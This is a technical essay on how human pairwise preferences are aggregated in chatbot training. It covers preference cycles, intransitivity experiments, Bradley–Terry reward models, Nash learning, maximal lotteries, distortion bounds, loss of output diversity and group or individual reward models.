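Each response gets two-thirds of the votes against one rival and a third against the other, so every average win rate is one half. Fitted scores follow average win rates, so all three scores are equal and the model predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. Raters who didn't care and tossed a coin each time would produce the same scores, even though the raw choice shares easily distinguish the two populations.

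A strict ranking isn't much better. The order A, B, C predicts the majority's choice on two pairs and the minority's on the third, so it gets (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3, or 55.6%, of choices right. No other order does better, and three of the six possible orders get only 44.4%. A model that makes a separate prediction for each pair gets 66.7%.

Scores can also look normal when there is a cycle. With these three rankings, majorities cycle whenever each group contains less than half of the raters. If the groups make up 45%, 30% and 25% of raters, then 70% choose A over B, 75% choose B over C, and 55% choose C over A. The average win rates against the other two responses are 57.5% for A, 52.5% for B and 40% for C, so the fitted scores rank A first and C last. The model predicts that 62% of raters choose A over C, but only 45% do.

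But a bad fit doesn't prove there is a cycle. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the model's predictions are wrong by 18 points on every pair. That is slightly worse than the 17 points for the three equal groups, yet the majorities don't cycle.

A better check is to compare the accuracy of the best strict ranking with that of separate predictions for each pair. In the 60–40 population, the ranking A, B, C predicts 73.3% of choices, as many as any model of the pairs could. With three equal groups, the best ranking is 11 percentage points less accurate than the separate predictions. The comparison should use choices that neither model was fitted to, because otherwise the separate predictions will also fit chance cycles.

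### A person who chooses in circles

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer picks the one with more experience. Suppose X has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Y has 123 and four years, and Z has 126 and two years. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z for their experience, but Z over X for intelligence. A rater could produce the same kind of cycle by picking the more accurate response when the difference in accuracy is obvious and the shorter one when it isn't.

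Tversky designed five gambles to provoke such choices. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble raised the probability by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Participants saw the prize as a number but the probability as part of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices already fitted the expected pattern. Over five weeks, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times.

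Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who usually picks x over y and y over z also usually picks x over z. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. The test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight participants. When Tversky explained transitivity to them afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

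The number of people who cycled depended on the gambles. In another group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability.

### Shifting rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that one person's repeated choices can cycle for the same reason as majority votes. Their example is a professor who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. She teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day, so her ranking of the places is consistent within a day but changes between days. Over many meetings, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, just like the three equal groups of raters.

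Even shifting rankings limit what the choice shares can be. If someone picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, both preferences must hold on at least 80% of occasions. On those occasions the person must also prefer x to z. In general, the shares must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The professor's shares give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so they just pass.

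The participant in Tversky's experiment described above chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%. The first two shares minus the third come to 1.15, which is over the limit of 1, but each share comes from only 20 choices. A proper test therefore takes all the inequalities together and compares the observed shares with the closest set that some mixture of consistent rankings could produce. It then calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. For this participant, Regenwetter and colleagues put that probability at 34%.

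Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one inequality, but only one violation was statistically significant, even though Tversky had selected people who seemed likely to cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on 18 students without screening them. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices failed the test, both from the same student, which is about as many as a 5% significance level would produce by chance. The test rejected 77% of simulated datasets whose true probabilities broke the inequalities, so it had a reasonable chance of finding violations.

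Passing the test doesn't prove that someone has consistent preferences. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the wrong option a third of the time, would have the same choice shares as the professor. Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the test also assumes people sample a ranking at random for each choice. If a mood lasts for a whole session, 20 choices provide less independent evidence than the test assumes.

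### Why counting cycles overstates them

Many studies ask people about each pair only once and count the cycles. Consistent people will produce some by accident. Take a rater who ranks the responses A, B, C but reports the opposite of their real preference with probability ε on each pair. A cycle appears if the choice between A and C is the only wrong one, or if it is the only right one:

chance of a cycle = (1 − ε)²ε + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

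If a rater ranks three items consistently but errs on each comparison independently with probability ε, the chance that the three answers form a cycle is ε(1 − ε). If the rater judges the same pair twice, the chance of two different answers is 2ε(1 − ε), which is double. Half the contradiction rate on repeated pairs is therefore a benchmark for the rate of cycles that error alone would produce. It is only a rough benchmark because people make more errors on some pairs than on others.

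In the eight conjoint studies that Clayton and colleagues repeated, respondents contradicted themselves 23% of the time. At that rate, about 11.5% of all sets of three profiles would appear cyclic even if every respondent had a consistent ranking. Five profiles contain ten sets of three, so respondents would show more than one cycle on average. Respondents who chose at random on every pair would show cycles in 25% of the sets.

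The number of cycles also depends on which choice is wrong. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks 102 options but reverses one pair when comparing them. This error creates one cycle if the two options are two places apart in the ranking, and 100 if they are the best and the worst.

In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, the student who failed the test had 29 cycles in one set of choices and 46 in the other, out of a possible 100. But another student passed with 55, so a researcher who relied on the count could have suspected the wrong person.

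### Using response times to find real cycles

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so if a cycle comes from errors on close decisions, at least one of its choices should be slow. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) tested this in two experiments with lotteries. In one, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in 20.6% of the potential cycles, and in 54% of those violations every choice in the cycle was faster than the participant's median. In the other experiment, the corresponding figures were 15.4% and 90%.

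Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also propose a stricter test. Under this test, a person counts as preferring x to y only if, for every time limit, they picked x within the limit at least as often as y. A cycle counts as genuine only if every preference in it passes this test.

For example, one participant chose the first of three lotteries over the second 55% of the time, the second over the third 80%, and the third over the first 60%. The last preference failed the test, so this cycle could have been noise. Another participant showed a different cycle, with shares of 65%, 90% and 60%, and all three preferences passed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial proportion of the violations are genuine.

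This test can rule out shifting rankings because it measures the average strength of preferences. On any one occasion, the utility differences between A and B, B and C, and C and A add up to zero. The average differences must also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. The conclusion depends on the assumption that stronger preferences always lead to faster choices. A rater who sometimes clicks without reading would violate it, because some of their fastest choices would be random.

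The most common cycles came from chains of small trade-offs. Participants repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, then switched back to a much larger prize with much worse odds. A rater might similarly accept a few more sentences for a little more detail several times in a row, but prefer the shortest response to the longest.

Other experiments have produced many cycles with carefully chosen lotteries. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found that a cycle can be the most common pattern.

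They based their lotteries on a mathematical paradox. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in lottery A, $1, $6 or $8 in lottery B, and $3, $5 or $7 in lottery C. All three pay $5 on average, but A has a five in nine chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and C has the same chance of paying more than A. Someone who always picks the lottery that will probably pay more therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

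So some people probably have cyclical preferences, at least between options designed to produce them. These experiments provide little evidence about how common such preferences are among raters of ordinary chatbot responses. Those responses differ in many ways at once, and nobody has arranged them in a careful sequence.

### Cycles in conjoint and chatbot data

An ordinary conjoint experiment can't directly reveal cycles in one respondent's choices. The computer generates new profiles for each task, so respondents almost never see the same three profiles in all three pairings.

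Robinson and colleagues came closer by showing respondents two of the profiles again after the main experiment. Respondents who had chosen between two profiles contradicted their earlier answer about 13% of the time, compared with about 22% for those who had ranked four or six. People who finished quickly were no more likely to contradict themselves.

Robinson and colleagues count these contradictions as violations of transitivity, but the contradictions measure inconsistency rather than cycles. Choosing differently between the same two profiles isn't a cycle, and a ranking can't contain one. By the benchmark above, a contradiction rate of 13% would produce apparent cycles in 6.5% of sets of three profiles. Together with the 11.5% from Clayton and colleagues' data, this suggests that error would be an unlikely explanation only if a conjoint study found cycles in clearly more than about 7–12%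 of sets.

Measurements of cycles in human comparisons of chatbot responses are hard to find. In datasets of these comparisons, the same rater rarely judges all three pairs in a set of three responses, and each pair usually has too few labels to establish which response a majority prefers.

Few labels can create majority cycles that don't exist in the population. In the 60–40 example, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. But if different raters label each pair, the recorded majorities form a cycle with these probabilities:

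| Raters per pair | Chance of a false cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 25 | 13% |
| 101 | 2% |

If the same raters label all three pairs without error and their number is odd, one of the two groups always has a majority, so no cycle can appear. This is a good reason to have the same people judge every pair. If raters choose by coin toss, a false cycle appears 25% of the time for any odd number of raters per pair, so adding raters doesn't help.

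To establish a real cycle, an analyst must show that each of the three majorities is too large to be due to chance. With 100 raters per pair and a 5% significance level, the winner of each pair needs at least 59 votes. If the population were made up of the three equal groups, this test would detect the cycle about 88% of the time. An analyst who searches thousands of sets of three responses needs a stricter threshold, because some sets will pass by chance.

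Comparisons by AI judges need a separate analysis. A language model may produce a cycle because, for example, it favours whichever response comes first, and that cycle is evidence about the model, not about people. Pooling the model's choices with human ones could also create a cycle that is in neither set alone.

### Whether more responses make cycles inevitable

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) concludes that majority cycles are almost unavoidable when there are many responses. For n responses and at least three raters, it proves that the chance of at least one cycle is no lower than

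1 − e^(−poly(n))

where poly(n) is a positive polynomial in n. The chance of avoiding cycles altogether therefore shrinks exponentially as the polynomial grows.

The classical version of the proof assumes that each rater is equally likely to hold any possible ranking. The 2025 result also allows certain structured departures from this assumption.

Random rankings produce more cycles as the number of responses grows. Three raters can rank three responses in 216 combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle in the majority preferences, so the chance of a cycle is 5.6% if they rank at random. Ten responses contain 120 different sets of three, so three raters ranking them at random would produce nearly seven three-way cycles on average.

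But raters with completely random rankings don't agree about anything. In the population as a whole, they split 50–50 on every pair of responses, so cycles in a small panel depend on who happens to be on it, and would also appear if raters tossed coins. Real raters usually agree that some responses are better than others. If more than half of them share the same ranking, majorities can't cycle, however many responses there are. Majority cycles also seem to be rare in national election surveys. Only data can show whether raters' rankings are close enough to random for the theorem to apply.

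The theorem also counts a cycle anywhere in the list, even among the three worst responses. Such a cycle matters little if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in a direct vote, because training on majority votes would still rank that response first, as Xiao and colleagues showed.

The paper also proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if there is no cycle. Without a cycle, some set of scores ranks the winner of every vote above the loser, but training may not find it. In the 60–40 example, scores that rank A first, B second and C third would match every majority, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly sampled comparisons ranks B first.

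### Models that keep the pairs

A developer who finds an important cycle can use a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a rater is to pick the first. It replaces the difference in scores in the Bradley–Terry formula with a function v of both responses:

P(a rater picks A over B) = σ(v(A, B)), where v(B, A) = −v(A, B)

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which v(A, B) = r(A) − r(B). For the three equal groups, v is ln 2, or about 0.69, for A against B, B against C, and C against A. No scores could produce these values, because the three differences between scores would have to add up to zero, and these values are all positive.

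We can build such a function by giving each response a position on a plane instead of a single number. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle and v depends on the angle from one response to the other, each response can beat the next one around the circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The developer gives up having one score per response. A hundred responses need only 100 scores but form 4,950 pairs, and the model's predictions for those pairs may not produce a consistent ranking. The extra flexibility also makes it easier for the model to learn false cycles from sparse data.

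Without a ranking of the responses, the developer needs another way to decide what the chatbot should produce. One option is a maximal lottery, which gives each response a probability such that no alternative would win more than half of the votes against a response drawn from the lottery. For the three equal groups, each response gets a probability of one third. If the chatbot instead produced A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, C would win 54% of the votes against it, counting ties as half.

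When the groups make up 45%, 30% and 25%, the lottery gives a very different result from the average win rates:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 57.5% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Probability in the maximal lottery | 50% | 10% | 40% |

C has the lowest average win rate but a large share of the lottery because it is the only response that beats A.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries as an alternative to standard RLHF. With maximal lotteries, unlike average win rates, adding a duplicate gives no option an advantage. Adding an exact copy of C to the list splits C's probability between the original and the copy, and leaves the probabilities of A and B unchanged.

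With a maximal lottery, a user who asks the same question three times may get three conflicting answers. This may be acceptable for a poem, but not for advice on whether to take a medicine. A maximal lottery also doesn't protect minorities when there is a Condorcet winner. In the 60–40 example, it always produces A, which 40% of raters rank last. It would do the same if the split were 51–49, regardless of how strongly any rater felt.

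A developer can't list every possible chatbot response and calculate a lottery over them. Nash learning from human feedback has the same goal, but it trains the chatbot directly on pairwise preferences, without first reducing them to scores. In a simple version, the chatbot generates two responses, a preference model predicts which one raters would pick, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the predicted winner. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. Halpern and colleagues also credit the method with guarantees about welfare.

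Cycles can make this training unstable. A chatbot that always produces A would do better by switching to C, then to B, and then back to A. Developers can reduce this instability by averaging the chatbot's policies over the course of training, or by penalising it for moving away from the starting model. The penalty also pulls the result away from the maximal lottery and towards what the starting model tended to produce.

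Nash learning also makes progress harder to measure. In standard RLHF, a developer can watch the average reward score rise, although the rise may be misleading. A chatbot competing against itself wins half the time throughout training, so the developer has to test it against a fixed set of opponents. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the result can depend on which opponents the developer chooses. A chatbot that has moved from A to C looks better when tested against A and worse when tested against B.

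## Choosing between one score and several

Suppose every rater wants the correct answer to a chemistry question, but each misreads one of the two responses 20% of the time, so the vote splits 80–20. A chatbot that copied this split would repeat the raters' mistakes, so everyone is better off if it nearly always gives the correct answer. Now suppose 80% of raters want recipes in grams and 20% want them in cups. The vote and the fitted score are the same as before, but a chatbot that always uses grams gives a fifth of its users recipes in units they don't want.

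One score per response is adequate if raters mostly agree, their remaining disagreements look like error, and the fitted model reproduces the choice shares. A good fit isn't enough by itself, because equal scores for three responses fit perfectly when half of the raters rank them X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. With only two responses, one score for each can reproduce any split.

Factual questions, coding and simple instructions often meet all three conditions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) concludes that RLHF works well when the target is well defined. When the right weighting of different aims is uncertain, training on one fixed weighting makes the chatbot favor responses that suit that weighting. Keeping the aims separate leaves more good responses to choose from later.

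### How optimisation magnifies small gaps

Take two responses that the starting model produces equally often, and let p be the share of raters who choose the first. The best chatbot under the usual training objective produces them in the ratio

(p / (1 − p))^(1/τ)

where τ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to the 10th to 100th power.

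| Raters who choose the first response | Chatbot gives it, τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

With more than two responses, the highest-scoring response may not be the one the majority chooses, and optimisation magnifies its lead. In the A, B, C example, B scores 0.305 higher than A, although 60% of raters choose A. Setting τ = 0.1 multiplies that lead by 10, so the chatbot gives B 21 times as often as A.

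This magnification is useful when raters split because of error, since it works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, much of which researchers attribute to random noise. But the same τ also applies to prompts where the raters really disagree.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case, where the chatbot virtually ignores minority preferences, "preference collapse". They show that a perfect reward model would not prevent it. Even a mild setting can misrepresent raters, because the starting model also influences the result. If raters split 50–50 but the starting model gives one response 90% of the time, the optimised chatbot will still do so.

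Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the best chatbot gives each response a probability proportional to e^score. In their experiments, the change reduced the divergence between the chatbot and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

But the remedy matches the reward model, which can differ from the raters' preferences. In the A, B, C example, it would produce A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, even though 60% of raters rank A first and none rank C first.

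Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty into two parts that a developer can adjust separately, one for variety and one for staying close to the starting model. At one setting, the trained model reproduces a two-way split in raters' preferences exactly, apart from the influence of the starting model. They trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After standard training, the model kept giving the doctor the same name. Sampling more randomly added variety but also produced strings of non-words, while their method added variety with much less damage to the text. The method worked best at settings between standard training and full proportionality, and they suggest this is partly because some of the variation in the data is noise.

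### Measured losses of diversity

These formulas describe a perfectly optimised chatbot. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied what happens in practice using Olmo 3, a family of open models with a public copy from each training stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the original model's diversity.

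| Version | Training on example responses | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training removed much more diversity from the Instruct version than from the Think version, probably because the Think version had little diversity left by then. The preference data for Instruct included pairs judged by GPT models, so the 23-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of human comparisons. On prompts from PRISM, many about contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity overall.

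Some of this loss of variety is desirable, since a model's answers become less varied when it stops giving wrong ones. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to measure how much of the loss remained among correct answers alone. It was 38% on a coding test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the problem back further. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts and found that the responses were already very similar after training on examples. Later stages increased the similarity only modestly. In another experiment, they taught a base model the format of a metaphor without showing it any about time, and it still used one image more than any other. Adding the example "Time is a sandwich" made little difference, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river. They conclude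 that training on examples mostly reveals and strengthens habits from pretraining.

A loss of diversity is not certain either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the target data, and that further training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

So preference training is one cause of uniform answers, but usually not the largest in these models. Changing how a developer combines raters' choices won't restore variety that the model lost earlier. Variety is also a poor measure of representation, because a chatbot could phrase A in a hundred different ways and never offer B to the 40% of raters who prefer it.

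### Distortion: how much mean utility training can lose

Strong optimisation would matter less if the scores at least pointed towards responses with high mean utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly they can fail. They define

distortion = highest achievable mean utility / mean utility the method achieves

and take the worst case over all populations that fit their assumptions. A method with a distortion of 1 always does as well as possible, and one with a distortion of 2 can lose half of the achievable utility.

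They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no person's strongest preference can count for more than 1. Each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

P(a person picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y)))

β measures how reliably choices follow utility, and is the same for everyone. With β = 5, a person picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, but picks the better of two responses only 62% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.1. The analysis covers one prompt and unlimited comparisons. It compares the chatbot with the best chatbot that stays equally close to the starting model.

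Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes one comparison. Suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β = 5, the minority nearly always picks the special response, and the majority picks it 38% of the time. Together they choose it in about half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits 50–50, so no method can find the special response except by luck. Its mean utility is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 of the others.

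Gölz and colleagues prove that, with enough responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The lower bound on distortion is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences without reducing them to scores, achieves exactly this bound. Standard RLHF and direct preference optimisation do worse. With no limit on how far the chatbot may move from the starting model, their distortion can reach roughly β when β is large, which is twice the lower bound, but it never exceeds the square of that bound (6.4 for β = 5).

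When the chatbot has to stay close to the starting model, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three responses, such as a full answer, a partial answer and a niche answer. Suppose β = 5 and 97% of people value the full answer at 1, the partial answer at 0.2 and the niche answer at 0. The other 3% value the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0.

If 99% of the responses drawn for comparison are full answers, the partial and niche answers are mostly compared with full answers and nearly always lose. The niche answer loses slightly less often because its few supporters choose it reliably, so it gets a higher score than the partial answer. This does no harm if the chatbot can give the full answer. But if the starting model almost never produces the full answer, and the chatbot must stay close to that model, training favors the niche answer over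 the partial one. Mean utility is then 0.03 instead of 0.19. In a similar example with β = 10, mean utility falls by a factor of more than 600.

Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares the chatbot only with alternatives that are equally close to the starting model. The example also depends on comparing responses that the starting model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the compared responses come from the starting model, so sampling responses from that model is a sensible precaution.

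The guarantee for Nash learning is still weak when people choose consistently, and there is none if they never make errors. In the A, B, C example, Nash learning always produces A. If the raters who rank A first like B almost as much, B has the higher mean utility, and standard training does better. Lower distortion means a better worst case, but a particular population may be very different from that case.

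### Predicting a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, keeps the ordinary comparisons but predicts a range of scores for each response. In the simpler version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(a rater picks A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The share of variation that the responses themselves explain is then

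variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

This figure fell from 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves of the HH-RLHF data to 0.53 on the mixed data. A second version, which predicts probabilities for a list of possible scores, also detected the mixing. Its figure fell from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41.

A developer can also use the range of scores to be cautious, ranking responses by a low percentile instead of the mean. On the mixed data, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The second version preferred it for 32.1% when ranking by the mean, but for 13.4% when ranking by the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

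This method needs no new data and only a small change to the model, but a cautious ranking can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In the Pell Grant example, if the model attributes the disagreement to the response that mentions the grant, a cautious ranking leaves out information that a minority badly needs. If it attributes the disagreement to the other response, a cautious ranking includes the grant. With only two responses, their variances appear in the formula only as a sum, so the raters' choices can't determine which attribution is right.

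### Separate scores for groups

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can fit a reward model for each group. In the A, B, C example, one model would rank the responses A, B, C and the other would rank them B, C, A, so every user could get their favourite response.

Real groups overlap, and fitting a separate model to every combination of traits such as age and expertise would soon leave too little data for each. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, solve this with a single policy. It keeps a mix of responses for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for their groups. After a user makes a comparison, the method updates the mix for every group that includes them. The final policy averages all the versions from training.

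They prove that this gives every listed group the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, even with one comparison per user. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the policy is free to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Adding groups requires little extra data unless the groups are small. For a group with 5% of users, the total dataset must be about 20 times as large as the one needed to get the same precision for the whole population.

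Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. They trained the policy on one simulated comparison per person and used the ratings to measure utility. Distortion here is the ratio measured in this data, not a worst case over populations. For the worst-off group, the method's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. Training one policy for everyone raised average utility but left several groups worse off than random choice.

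The advantage over random choice is modest, and the researchers chose the groups after seeing some of the data. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?". The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the new method, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random choice. Two of the six answers were wrong, which partly explains these results.

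Group policies require information about which group each user belongs to, and the guarantee covers only groups that someone has listed. Knowing a user's age and occupation helps only if they predict what the user wants.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Halpern and colleagues, proposes a way to avoid defining groups. The method fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed choice shares. In the A, B, C example, giving 60% of the weight to a model that ranks the responses A, B, C and 40% to one that ranks them B, C, A reproduces all three shares exactly. No other mixture of consistent rankings does.

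The mixture is unique because all raters prefer B to C. When every pair splits 50–50, many mixtures fit equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove that the models describe real groups. The method also needs reliable estimates of the share of raters who choose each response, which large chatbot datasets rarely provide.

A developer could use such a set of models to show several answers side by side, write a compromise, pick an answer that fits the user's stated preference, or choose a model at random for each request.

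### Scores for individuals

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) makes the score depend on the person as well as the response. A five-year-old who asks what a star is may want to hear about a giant glowing ball, while a scientifically minded adult may prefer plasma and gravity. The paper's reward model gives each combination of a personal characteristic and a response feature a weight, then adds up the results.

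A model with a separate weight for each pairing of 50 characteristics and 4,096 features has 204,800 weights. Lee and colleagues assume that a few underlying factors, such as a taste for simplicity, explain most of the pattern in these weights. With five factors, the model needs (50 + 4,096) × 5 = 20,730 weights. Their method also lowers estimates that the data leave uncertain, which helps when future users differ from the raters. In simulations and on the PersonalLLM benchmark, the method came closer to the best possible reward than earlier methods did.

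The model still treats two people with the same recorded characteristics as identical. To tailor it further, a developer has to collect more personal data. Halpern and colleagues also warn that tailoring answers to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce views they already hold.

Another approach infers a new user's preferences from a few of their own comparisons, without retraining. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give these comparisons to a transformer, which then predicts the user's next choice. They prove that the transformer can remain biased for some users even with unlimited comparisons, and that adding response times removes the bias.

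Sun and colleagues prove this only for a simplified one-layer transformer, though they present it as a limit on what choices can reveal. They assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of known features. If so, ordinary logistic regression on unlimited varied comparisons would recover the person's weights without response times, so the limit comes from the network. In practice, a user will provide only a few comparisons, and response times could still help with those.

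### The case for each rule

If everyone must get the same chatbot, somebody has to decide how to treat disagreement. Suppose utilities are comparable between people, and the 60% who rank A first value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the 40% who rank B first value B at 1 and A at 0.

| Aim | What the chatbot gives | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average win rate | B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
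| Majority rule | A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Greatest mean utility | A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| A random rater's favourite | A 60%, B 40% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | A 47%, B 53% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Separate answers | Each group's favourite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats aims like these as different ways of choosing from one set of achievable outcomes. If the choice is a random rater's favourite, nobody gains by lying, because a rater's answer matters only when that rater is picked.

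Choosing one broadly acceptable answer makes the most sense when a bad response does more harm than an excellent one does good, as with a chatbot's default tone. But which response ranks highest depends on which others it is compared with.

Under majority rule, votes about C have no effect on the choice between A and B. Condorcet complained in 1788 that Borda's method, by contrast, lets votes about Jack influence the choice between Peter and Paul. Anyone can also check a majority result by counting votes. Majority rule is easiest to defend when different people lose on different questions. If the same 40% lose every time, the chatbot never follows their preferences on those questions, however weakly the majority prefers the other answers.

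The best-known argument for mean utility comes from the economist John Harsanyi. If you had an equal chance of being any of the raters, you would want the response with the highest mean utility, because it would give you the highest expected utility. Maximizing mean utility is difficult, though, because ordinary comparisons don't reveal how strongly people feel.

People who want to protect minorities reject the idea that a large gain for some always makes up for a loss to others. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the users and 1 to the rest. Both have a mean utility of 2, but multiplying the utilities of the two halves gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so a rule that maximises the product selects the first.

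Maximising the result for the worst-off group goes further and can greatly reduce mean utility. If 99% of users value only one response and 1% value only another, this rule gives each response half the time, and mean utility falls from 0.99 to 0.50. A limit on how much any group may lose seems more reasonable, though someone still has to decide which groups count.

Separate answers do best in the table because they avoid the conflict, and they are usually the right choice for tastes and practical needs. A user can ask for grams or cups, for example. Separate answers are much harder to defend when the question has a correct answer, since whether a medicine is safe doesn't depend on which answer a group prefers. They also don't help when a response affects people other than the user, since someone who wants instructions for a weapon may be satisfied with a response that endangers others.

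### Which rules people use for others

In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) asked participants to make decisions for groups of five people. Each participant saw how the five ranked the options, then assigned them work tasks or chose a Swiss political party to receive a donation on their behalf. Participants had no stake in the result. The researchers compared each participant's decisions with those that various voting rules would have produced.

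Few participants followed majority rule. Most acted as if they gave each option points for its rank and chose the option with the most points. More than 60% favoured compromise even more strongly than Borda count does, giving more weight to moving an option from last place to second than from second to first. Samples of the general population in the United States and Sweden gave similar results.

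In the A, B, C example, suppose a first place earns 1 point, a second place s points and a last place none. A averages 0.6 points per rater and B averages 0.4 + 0.6s, so B wins whenever s is greater than one third. In a Borda count, s is one half, and the more compromise-minded participants set it higher. Most of these participants would therefore choose B, which is also the result of standard reward training.

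Participants also seemed to treat rankings as evidence of how strongly people felt. Removing an option that a participant hadn't chosen didn't affect the decision if the participant could still see where everyone had ranked it. When the researchers removed it from the rankings too, decisions often changed.

This is some support for average win rates as a default, but dividing tasks among five people is very different from setting the behaviour of a chatbot with millions of users. The participants chose one option for a whole group and could not give each member a different one. Ambuehl and Bernheim also note that people who choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will hold, tend to favour the greatest total utility. The rule the public endorses could therefore depend on how a developer asks the question.

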